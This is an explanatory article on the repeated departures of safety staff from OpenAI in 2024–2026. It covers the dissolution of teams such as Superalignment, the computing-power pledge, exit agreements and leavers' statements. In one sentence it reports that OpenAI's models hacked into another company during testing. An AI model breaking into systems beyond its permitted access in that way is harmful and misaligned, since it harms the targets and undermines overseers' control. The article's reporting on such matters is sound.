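# Repeated departures of safety staff from OpenAI: did the pattern strengthen the warning or make it routine?

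## The question, and the teams that people left

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and it added a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for larger research. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business since October 2025, and the business is now a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, the company also commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe, and promises that if a safety-minded rival comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and help it.

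"Safety staff" here means OpenAI employees whose main work was alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), preparedness for catastrophic risks, safety systems, or governance and readiness for advanced AI. Many of them have left since early 2024. Some issued public warnings, some left without comment, and others were dismissed. When Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving, The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called him "the latest in a string of senior safety figures" to leave or lose their place in a reorganisation. Gizmodo compared his job to drumming for Spinal Tap, the spoof rock band that cannot keep a drummer. A month later, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* called Chloé Bakalar "the latest in a string of safety leaders".

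Calling a departure "the latest in a string" can mean that the evidence is mounting or that the departure is old news. Which meaning is right depends on whether many exits are better evidence of trouble than one and, separately, on whether people responded more or less strongly as the exits accumulated.

### What the teams did

Superalignment was the most ambitious of the teams. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Current methods rely on humans to judge what a model does, and humans will not reliably judge AI that much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it work on the problem. OpenAI pledged the team 20%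 of the computing power it had secured by then, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got close to that share. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left.

The Preparedness team worked on nearer-term dangers. It assessed whether OpenAI's models could enable a catastrophe, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people. Under that framework, the company rated each model from "low" to "critical" on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act by itself. It promised not to release any model that still scored above "medium" with safeguards in place. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework remains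 in place, but the company broke up the team later that year, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported.

Safety Systems, the team that Heidecke led, works on the safety of models being prepared for public release. OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Safety* lists the team's work as evaluations, safeguards, red teaming (attacking one's own models to find their weaknesses) and deployment decisions. In July 2026 the chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under a vice-president who also runs research, so that they would have a say earlier in decisions about models. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

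AGI Readiness, a policy team, advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world could handle AI that matches or surpasses human intellect, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. Its leader, Miles Brundage, took readiness to include governing such systems as well as building and releasing them safely. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, when Brundage resigned, and moved its members to other teams.

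Some of its projects went to Mission Alignment, a small team that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced the month before under Joshua Achiam. The new team's purpose, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, was to promote the company's mission. OpenAI closed the team in early 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere. The Next Web and Gizmodo treated it as the successor to Superalignment, but the resemblance is mostly in the name. Superalignment was a technical research programme with a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power, while Altman had asked Achiam to work across the company on its culture and on whatever else the mission needed.

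The mix-up affects the count. In July 2026 The Next Web listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as the teams OpenAI had shut. When the Preparedness team closed, the same outlet called it the third safety structure to go, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and left out Mission Alignment. Lists of people vary just as much. In October 2024 Fortune placed Brundage's exit in a series that included Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who was not safety staff by the definition above. Gizmodo counted Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health. A broad definition gives a longer list that looks more like ordinary turnover at a big company, while a strict one gives fewer names with more in common. Closing a team also did not always mean losing its members, since OpenAI often moved them to other teams.

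### Two earlier breaks

The exits since 2024 followed an earlier split. In 2021, siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei and nine other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now a leading competitor. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* attributed the split to disagreement over safety. Obsolete's *End of an Era* relayed reports that the group had first tried to push Altman out, an account Anthropic disputes.

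In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in him. Sutskever was one of the directors who voted to remove him. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) recounts how Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's largest outside backer, Microsoft, quickly negotiated Altman's return. More than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter asking for Altman to return. Sutskever apologised and signed it too, and new directors replaced most of those who had voted Altman out.

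The crisis affects how to count the departures that followed. Gizmodo checked a copy of the staff letter with 702 signatures and did not find Leike or his Superalignment colleagues Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, all of whom had left by the following May. They may have signed a later version. Still, if several people left because of the same quarrel, their departures are not fully independent evidence of what was wrong, even if each of them was right.

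### Evidential weight and persuasive weight

An event's evidential weight is how much it should change a careful reasoner's belief in a claim. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event is if the claim is true than if it is false. An event's persuasive weight is how much it actually changes what an audience believes or does.

Suppose a tenant in a block of flats reports a smell of gas, and the manager worries about it all evening. Over the next month, nine more tenants, who live on different floors and don't know one another, report the same smell. A burnt pan or a nervous tenant might explain one report but is unlikely to explain ten, so the case for a leak is much stronger than it was on the first day. But the manager has now had ten reports and no explosion, and ignores the tenth. Repetition has made the reports stronger evidence when taken together,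 but has also made the newest one less persuasive.

A manager can also give repeated reports too much weight. If all ten tenants had only heard about the smell from the same neighbour, the later notes would add almost nothing, but a manager who took them for ten separate discoveries might empty the building. Researchers call it correlation neglect when people treat reports that share a source as independent.

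Part of the manager's calm may be justified, since a month without an explosion is some evidence against a leak. This reasoning is weaker in OpenAI's case, because the Superalignment team worried about systems that nobody had yet built. Earlier models caused no catastrophe, but that is little evidence that those systems would be safe.

### Three views of the pattern

On the accumulation view, each further exit strengthens the warning. Safety staff see things that outsiders cannot, and many gave up money and influence to leave. One person may leave because of exhaustion, a better offer or a bad manager. When people from different teams keep leaving over more than two years, those explanations become harder to believe and a shared cause becomes more likely. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, told Fortune (2024) that departures had decimated the researchers working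 on AGI safety. Two months later Obsolete called Brundage's resignation "yet another sign that OpenAI, as we knew it, is dead".

The dilution view holds that repetition makes exits seem normal, so audiences give each new one less weight, however much it deserves. Gizmodo's drummer joke fits this view. So does the headline of Chang (2026), *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, where a safety exit is one item in the story of a stock-market listing. The accumulation view could also be true, because the evidence as a whole can grow more damning while each new departure gets less attention.

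The ordinary-turnover view, which competes with the accumulation view, holds that most of these exits are what any fast-growing firm in a hot labour market would show. Altman said something similar when Murati resigned in September 2024: "Leadership changes are a natural part of companies, especially companies that grow so quickly" (Fortune, 2024). He was speaking of executives, and he admitted that the abruptness of that change was not natural. By Obsolete's count, OpenAI grew from 770 employees to 1,700 in under a year, and a firm that doubles in size will see about twice as many people leave even if nobody has become unhappier. Executives outside safety left too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all left within about a month in the summer of 2026, and one source described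 the departures as an overdue clearing-out of weak managers. On roles that disappear, a spokesperson told the Financial Times that ethics at OpenAI does not belong to one person or team (*OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*).

These views lead to different expectations.

| View | Turnover figures | News coverage | Public and political reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
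| Accumulation | Safety staff leave faster than comparable colleagues, and faster than safety staff at rival companies | Reporters set each exit beside the earlier ones and look for a common cause | Concern grows with the number of exits, provided that audiences weigh evidence well |
| Dilution | No prediction | Later exits get shorter and more formulaic stories than earlier exits of similar rank | Each exit moves opinion less than a similar one did before |
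| Ordinary turnover | Safety staff leave at about the same rate as other technical staff | Attention follows the fame of the leaver and the company's business news | Little lasting reaction, and little reason for any |

Turnover figures are the best test of whether the departures add up to a stronger warning or are ordinary turnover. News coverage is a less precise test. Headlines that treat a departure as routine could mean that repetition has weakened the warning, but they could also mean that the departures are ordinary turnover, or that later leavers were less prominent or had less to say.

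Even if safety staff were leaving at a normal rate, Leike's stated reason for leaving would still be testimony. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The reports about Superalignment's missing computing power do not depend on anyone's resignation.

### What the evidence can show

Company documents, leavers' own statements and press reports can establish who left, when, and what they said. It is harder to tell why some leavers said nothing. According to Obsolete, from at least 2019 OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. The practice became public only in May 2024, so people who left quietly before then may have been content, or may have stayed silent to protect their equity.

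Researchers can compare turnover figures with a base rate, the share of staff who would leave in a given period for ordinary reasons. A rate well above it would need explaining, but the figures alone wouldn't show why people left. Researchers can also use probability theory to calculate how far a series of exits should shift a belief, and how much less it should shift if the people leaving share a grievance or a source of information. The accuracy of those calculations depends on the estimates used in them.

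Judging whether the departures persuaded people requires other evidence. News archives show how prominently editors covered each exit and how they described it, but not how readers reacted. Experiments on repeated warnings can isolate cause and effect, but most of them study subjects far from AI companies, such as storms or alarms. The closest thing to a direct measure is what companies, politicians and the public did, but the resignations were never the only news that could have influenced them. In the summer of 2026, while the heads of safety systems and ethics were leaving, OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into another company during testing. According to the Financial Times, it then said it would slow work on its next model to strengthen security. Anyone who became more worried about OpenAI in those weeks had reasons to worry besides the departures.

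## The exits of February to September 2024

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 without giving a public reason, then testified at a US Senate hearing on AI in September. Between those dates, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, lost both leaders of its Superalignment team and closed the team. A reporter also revealed that few former employees had criticised the company because exit agreements forbade it.

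| Name | Date (2024) | Work at OpenAI | Manner of leaving | Public reason | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | 15 February | Superalignment | Resigned | None until the summer, then loss of trust | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | April | Superalignment | Dismissed | OpenAI alleged a leak | Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm |
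| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Governance | Resigned | Loss of confidence in OpenAI's conduct | AI Futures Project |
| Cullen O'Keefe | April | Policy and law | Resigned | Took another job | Institute for Law & AI |
| Ilya Sutskever | 14 May | Chief scientist, Superalignment co-leader | Resigned | A personal project | Founded his own AI company |
| Jan Leike | 14 May | Head of alignment, Superalignment co-leader | Resigned | Dispute over the company's priorities | Anthropic |
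| Gretchen Krueger | Gave notice 14 May | Policy research | Resigned | Shared Leike's concerns and had others | – |
| John Schulman | August | Co-founder, alignment lead after Leike | Resigned | Wanted to concentrate on alignment | Anthropic |
| Seven researchers whom Fortune named | By late August | AGI safety | Left | No joint statement | Several to Anthropic |

In May, two lists each named seven departed safety researchers, but the names differed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* included O'Keefe. *OpenAI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), left out O'Keefe because his work was in policy and law, and included Ryan Lowe, who had said little about why he was leaving.

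### February to April

Saunders had managed four people in Superalignment who studied what happens inside language models. In May he posted a summary of that work on the forum LessWrong, under the name William_S, and gave the date of his resignation. When readers asked why he had left and why he was posting, he answered, "No comment." Gizmodo's *William Saunders*, an entry in a list of departures, described his reason as unclear. He later worked at METR and has since left, according to METR's *William Saunders*.

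In April OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Based on public information, thezvi thought the breach sounded technical and harmless, but acknowledged that OpenAI might have had no choice. Aschenbrenner told his side in a podcast interview. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, he had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter calling on the board to resign and had written a memo about what he saw as poor security. OpenAI had not responded more than a week after the interview.

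These dismissals should be counted separately from the resignations because the company made the decision. If OpenAI's account is right, they are not evidence that anyone had lost faith in its safety work. But they may be more worrying than a resignation if Aschenbrenner's account is right and complete, since a researcher lost his job after raising a security concern.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance. He left in April 2024, although some outlets date his exit to 2023. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the April date, as does *Exodus at OpenAI* by Goldman (2024), who interviewed him, and forum users noticed on 18 April that he had gone. He wrote in his LessWrong profile, *Daniel Kokotajlo*, that he quit OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the ...".

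O'Keefe left the same month to become director of research at the Institute for Law & AI. He said publicly that he was under no obligation to avoid criticising OpenAI. Of that spring's exits, his looks most like an ordinary career move. One small hint that there was more to it is that neither he nor Kokotajlo was among the 702 names on the copy of the November staff letter that Gizmodo checked.

### The end of Superalignment

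On Monday 13 May OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. The next day Sutskever announced that he was leaving after almost a decade, and within hours Leike posted only "I resigned." Leike explained why on Friday, the same day news came out that OpenAI was dissolving Superalignment. The company told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it would move them to other jobs.

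Sutskever's exit was partly a formality. People familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that he had not returned to work after Altman's reinstatement and had played no part in directing the team since. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had joined Superalignment on leave from his university, traced Sutskever's resignation to the boardroom crisis but wrote that Leike's had shocked him and others. He also confirmed that the company was splitting up the team and merging it into other teams.

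Holmes defended the reorganisation in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, granting that critics had good reason for doubt but seeing a possible advantage in moving the researchers into OpenAI's main research arm, where they would no longer be isolated. The work continued under Schulman, who took over from Leike, and Kokotajlo later told Goldman that some of the team's former members were still allowed to work on similar projects. But OpenAI no longer had a separate team for it with its own leaders, four-year goal and public claim on resources.

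Krueger gave notice on the same Tuesday. In a post on X the following week, she wrote that she had decided independently and resigned a few hours before hearing about Sutskever and Leike. She shared their concerns and had others, including OpenAI's decision-making, accountability and openness, and how its technology might affect inequality and the environment. Her resignation therefore counts as a separate judgement, though she formed it inside the same company and after the same boardroom crisis. Without the post, an outsider would reasonably have assumed that she was following Leike.

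### A fifth of the computing power

Leike's complaint about resources was the easiest part of his case to check, because OpenAI had published a number. In July 2023 it promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute here means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

Kahn, who reported the shortfall for Fortune, wrote that OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter and that Superalignment's regular allocation was far below 20%. Executives also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. Kahn reported that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals and that others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage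 held back its more ambitious ideas. Two years later the New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it promised. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months. OpenAI could also have argued that other teams' work counted towards the 20%. Its announcement pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and said that the new team was its "chief basic research bet" but that it expected many other teams to contribute. Kahn reported no such argument from OpenAI, which did not respond to his request for comment.

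Generous readings of the pledge do not help OpenAI much. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's stock of chips was growing fast, so honouring the pledge would have taken a smaller share of its computing power each year. A plan to deliver most of the promised amount in the fourth year also makes little sense, because the team lasted less than a year.

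Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that access to chips got worse after the fight between Altman and the board in November 2023. With Sutskever gone, the team had lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. If so, the shortage may have resulted as much from office politics as from anyone's view of safety. Another source said that the problem had been there from the start, which would mean OpenAI was neglecting the pledge while the team's leader still sat on the board. All six spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or equity, and people close to one team may well share its grievances, so their accounts are more reliable on the size of the budget than on the motives behind it.

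Altman first replied graciously to Leike, writing that he was right, that there was "a lot more to do", and that the company was committed to doing it. On 18 May, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed a longer reply. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and called for international governance early, and that it had built the foundations for releasing models safely, as with GPT-4. They expected the future to be harder, so safety work would have to rise with the stakes. They did not yet know when future systems would meet their safety bar, but said "it’s ok if that pushes out release timelines".

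In their reply, Altman and Brockman said nothing about the 20%. thezvi, who reprinted it in full, found no new information in it and no answer to Leike's concerns. But the reply does show a real disagreement. Altman and Brockman relied on "empirical understanding", which Kahn took to mean testing the models under development more than theorizing about far more powerful ones. OpenAI had set up Superalignment because it expected current methods to fail on AI much smarter than people. Someone who thinks testing each model will reveal the dangers in time can close such a team in good conscience, unlike someone who expects the methods to fail without warning.

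### Three parting statements

Kokotajlo, Leike and Sutskever left within weeks of one another, but their parting words are very different evidence on whether OpenAI was doing too little to make its future systems safe.

Leike's statement came from the person in charge of the work. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities "for quite some time". Beyond his own team's needs, he wanted much more effort to go into security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of the next models on society, and he doubted that the company was on course to get these right. He also praised his colleagues and urged them to change the culture from within.

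Few heads of research resign over their budgets and say so in public, as Leike did, and he had a published figure to compare his budget with. A sceptic can still read his thread as the complaint of a manager who lost a budget fight, since most heads of research think their field deserves more money. Leike then joined Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported, which gave him a stake in a competitor, although a researcher who wanted to carry on the same work with more support would have had few other places to go.

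Kokotajlo told Vox that he had joined OpenAI with "substantial hope" that it would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI, but that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". He was predicting how a few executives would act in a situation that had not yet arrived, and he did not attribute his loss of trust to any single decision. The Decoder noted that confidentiality agreements from when he was hired still limited what he could say.

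His statement carries weight because he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, believing he would lose equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. Hardly anyone gives up that much for an opinion they don't hold, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because people can sincerely believe a bad forecast.

Sutskever, by contrast, called OpenAI's path "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and ...". Hetzner, reporting the next day, took this to suggest that Sutskever was not leaving over safety. Taken at face value, his statement is evidence against the claim, and he knew the company as well as anyone.

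Sutskever's warm farewell is weak evidence that he wasn't worried, because he might well have written the same thing if he had been. Warm farewells are customary, and he probably held a great deal of equity that criticism could have put at risk. Six months earlier he had voted to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive he was now praising. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) described memos, compiled by Sutskever and others, that accused Altman of deceiving and manipulating people. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, linked Sutskever's departure to those of like-minded colleagues who thought OpenAI no longer cared enough about aligning AI with human interests.

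Still, Sutskever's praise should count for something. A promise not to criticise doesn't require a compliment, and Leike had shown with his two words that a leaver could keep quiet. A commenter quoted by thezvi fairly described two possibilities. Either Sutskever gave in to pressure or good manners, or he was not especially worried about OpenAI's direction and left for his new project. A tally that counts every departure equally would treat his as support for a claim he publicly contradicted.

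### What leavers had to sign

Leike published his thread on 17 May. The same day, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) explained why such statements were so rare. Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Those who signed it could never criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed. Departing staff stood to lose equity, likely worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign or later broke the agreement.

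Piper and others described the trap's two stages in posts that thezvi collected. Much of the pay at OpenAI came as units that entitled the holder to a share of future profits. New employees signed papers agreeing to forfeit these units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue, and nobody Piper spoke to had thought much about the line. They first saw OpenAI's version, which included a ban on criticism and a secrecy clause, when they were leaving. The ban covered opinions about public information, so a former researcher might have broken it by telling a friend that a published OpenAI paper was poor.

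Former employees remained under pressure after signing because they could sell their units only in sales that OpenAI organised, and the company could exclude them.

OpenAI retreated in stages. It first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company understood this as a change of policy, but a spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality". On 18 May Altman conceded that the exit papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity. He wrote that he had not known and should have, that it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and that worried former employees could contact him. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, the running log of that week, pointed out that the important question was whether OpenAI had threatened to take equity, regardless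 of whether it had taken any. Piper soon reported that Altman's signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. By the end of the month OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested equity and to release former staff from non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

OpenAI did not withdraw the duty of confidentiality, and outsiders could not easily tell whom it had released from the ban on criticising it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that the company had emailed some former employees to release them, but that few had confirmed this in public. The title refers to a trick used by internet companies that feared secret government demands for data. They posted a notice that they had received none, and could take it down if that changed. Similarly, a former employee who openly says "I am free to criticise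 OpenAI" lets the public know that the ban does not bind them, while a refusal to say so hints that it still might.

All this makes former employees' silence before May 2024 nearly useless as evidence. Outsiders could not tell who was free to complain, because those who weren't could not say so. O'Keefe, however, was free to complain, so the lack of a loud complaint from him means a little more.

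An outsider could have mistaken Saunders's February exit for ordinary turnover. In May he would not comment. Over the summer he told a podcast that he "really didn’t want to end up working for the Titanic of AI", as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. In August he and Kokotajlo wrote a letter about a Californian AI safety bill, which OpenAI opposed. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they said they had resigned because they "lost trust" that the company would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. His view may have hardened after he left, so the later statements are an imperfect guide to what he thought in February, but they are a far better guide than his refusal to comment.

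Readers of the post by William_S argued about whether departing staff would have broken the agreement or leaked what they knew if they had seen something truly alarming. Some thought the lack of leaks could mean there was nothing to leak beyond office politics. Others replied that the most likely explanation was many subtle problems with no single damning proof, which would be hard to leak but could easily lead someone to resign. The lack of leaks is a reason to doubt that staff had discovered an imminent catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence against Leike's complaint that priorities had drifted over several years.

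### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI: five named former employees, two anonymous former employees and four anonymous current employees. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The named former OpenAI employees included Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. Wainwright had still been a researcher at OpenAI in mid-May, and had posted then that the company would be poorer without Leike. Leike and Sutskever were not among the named signatories. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

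The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little duty to share it. Until governments can oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few people able to hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't fill the gap, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question broke no law. The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

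- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding equity;
- to set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to let current and former staff raise concerns openly, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

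The last request was the boldest, but the signatories accepted that once a company had a proper anonymous process, employees should use it first.

The letter is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety work because its signatories wrote about AI companies in general and described no particular failure. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared the protest with the mood of the wider staff, most of whom had threatened to quit in November 2023 unless Altman came back. Platformer's interpretation was that they preferred working at a conventional start-up, whose commercial prospects could make their equity worth millions. The comparison shows that the signatories were a small minority, but it also gives a financial reason for the majority to be content.

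The four anonymous insiders matter more than the length of the list. The people who resign are the dissatisfied ones, so a series of exits can make a company look unhappier than it is. The four signatures show that some people who stayed were worried too, and their anonymity suggests that they did not feel safe saying so openly, even three weeks after OpenAI began to withdraw its threats.

### The summer departures

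Schulman lasted about three months as Leike's successor. In August he announced that he was going to Anthropic, writing that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He had little obvious reason to flatter a company he was leaving for its rival, and OpenAI had by then dropped its ban on criticism, so his denial deserves more weight than Sutskever's praise. It is also hard to reconcile with the account of the people around Superalignment, unless support improved after May or Schulman was judging it by a different standard.

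Later that month Goldman named seven more researchers who had left: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Three of them had co-written the December 2023 paper on weak models supervising strong ones, the team's best-known work. Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov had also worked on the paper, so seven of its twelve authors had left within nine months. By Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of the AGI safety researchers had left. He told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the departures: "I think it’s just people sort of individually giving up."

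He said he could not speak for all of them, but he guessed that most shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what could be published. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

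The boardroom crisis does not fully explain the departures, at least in Kokotajlo's case. He told Goldman that he had started thinking about leaving before November 2023, and that the removal of the board's safety-minded members "sealed the deal".

How much the departures mattered depended largely on how near the danger was. In an August 2024 essay, Saunders recalled colleagues at OpenAI who expected systems smarter than most humans within a few years. Prominent researchers outside the company, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought that year that AGI was decades off and that the talk of catastrophe was overblown. On their view, OpenAI could disband a team like Superalignment without much risk. The staff who left thought very little time remained, so a year of underfunding seemed to them a large part of it.

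Saunders made that argument to a Senate judiciary subcommittee in September, seven months after he left OpenAI without explanation. In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) told senators that companies like OpenAI were raising billions of dollars to build AGI.

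## The exits from October 2024 to October 2026

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left OpenAI a month after Saunders testified. He had a broader complaint, as he thought that no AI company was ready for AGI. His tone was friendlier, and he accused nobody of breaking a promise. People who left later blamed the race between companies, advertising in ChatGPT, or OpenAI's habit of finding dangers by trial and error. Several gave no safety reason, and some of the changes that journalists listed alongside the exits were transfers within OpenAI.

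| Name | Date | Work at OpenAI | Manner of leaving | Public reason | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Head of AGI Readiness | Resigned | Limits on publishing, wish for independence | Welcomed his plans, moved his team elsewhere |
| Lilian Weng | November 2024 | Head of safety systems | Resigned | Ready for something new | – |
| Richard Ngo | November 2024 | Forecasting and governance | Resigned | Less trust that his work would do good | – |
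| Rosie Campbell | November 2024 | Policy research | Resigned | Change of culture, no place for her work | – |
| Steven Adler | Late 2024, announced January 2025 | Safety research | Resigned | Alarm at the race to AGI | – |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Spring 2025 | Head of Preparedness | Changed jobs | Return to hands-on work | Spread the work over several teams |
| Andrea Vallone | End of 2025 | Safety research on mental health | Resigned | No complaint | Would look for a successor |
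| Ryan Beiermeister | January 2026 | Safety executive | Dismissed | Denies the allegation | Alleged sexual discrimination |
| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026 | Research scientist | Resigned | Advertising in ChatGPT | Ads will not influence answers |
| Joshua Achiam | Summer 2026 | Mission Alignment, then chief futurist | Left | – | – |
| Johannes Heidecke | July 2026 | Head of safety systems | Left | – | Safety work belongs close to research |
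| Chloé Bakalar | August 2026 | Head of ethics | Left | – | Ethics is not one person's job |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | Autumn 2026, reported 1 October | Safety and alignment research | Dismissed | Deny wrongdoing | Breach of trust |
| David Robinson | October 2026 | Safety reports for launches | Resigned | A culture of trial and error | Still strengthening safeguards |

### Brundage and AGI Readiness

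Brundage announced on Wednesday 23 October 2024 that he would leave that Friday, after more than six years. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI (frontier labs build the most advanced models), and that the world was not ready either. In a qualification that Obsolete reprinted, he added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question. On that question, he said only that the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

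Brundage judged that OpenAI was unready, but he did not go as far as Leike, who had doubted that it was on course. A company can be unready for something that does not yet exist and still be on schedule. Brundage also judged every other company unready, so his statement is weak evidence that OpenAI was worse than its rivals. It is better evidence that the gaps were real, since he had advised OpenAI on them and believed that the people he advised agreed.

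Brundage left mainly because he wanted to publish freely. He had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and accepted that a company needs some, but for him they had "become too much". He also expected people to take his warnings more seriously if he spoke from outside the company. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage thought people often dismiss talk of urgency as hype when it comes from the industry. His account is milder than that of Kokotajlo, who described a "chilling effect" on publishing, but both describe constraints on publishing at OpenAI.

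Brundage added that he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do. A commenter quoted by Obsolete concluded that they had not been listening, because an adviser on such a fast-moving subject would be unlikely to run out of things to say. Meyer suggested a more ordinary cause, though only as a possibility. Brundage's job had once covered safety testing methods and current governance questions, but it had narrowed to how to handle a future AGI as OpenAI hired senior policy staff. OpenAI had also just given his economic research group to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Silicon Valley calls this "getting layered", and it happens to early employees at many growing firms. Brundage did not respond to Meyer's request for comment.

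Brundage and OpenAI parted cordially. Altman commented on a draft of Brundage's post, and OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, which he hesitated to accept because they might compromise his independence. A spokesperson said the company was excited to learn from his work. Obsolete suggested that his tone was gentle either because he had few complaints or because he worried that a harsh farewell would scare away safety-minded people who could still improve the company's culture. He did urge people to keep working there. In his farewell message he also told colleagues that they overestimated the consequences of raising concerns and had an obligation to raise them. This advice is some evidence against a climate of fear in 2024, although a senior adviser with an outside reputation could speak up at less risk than most.

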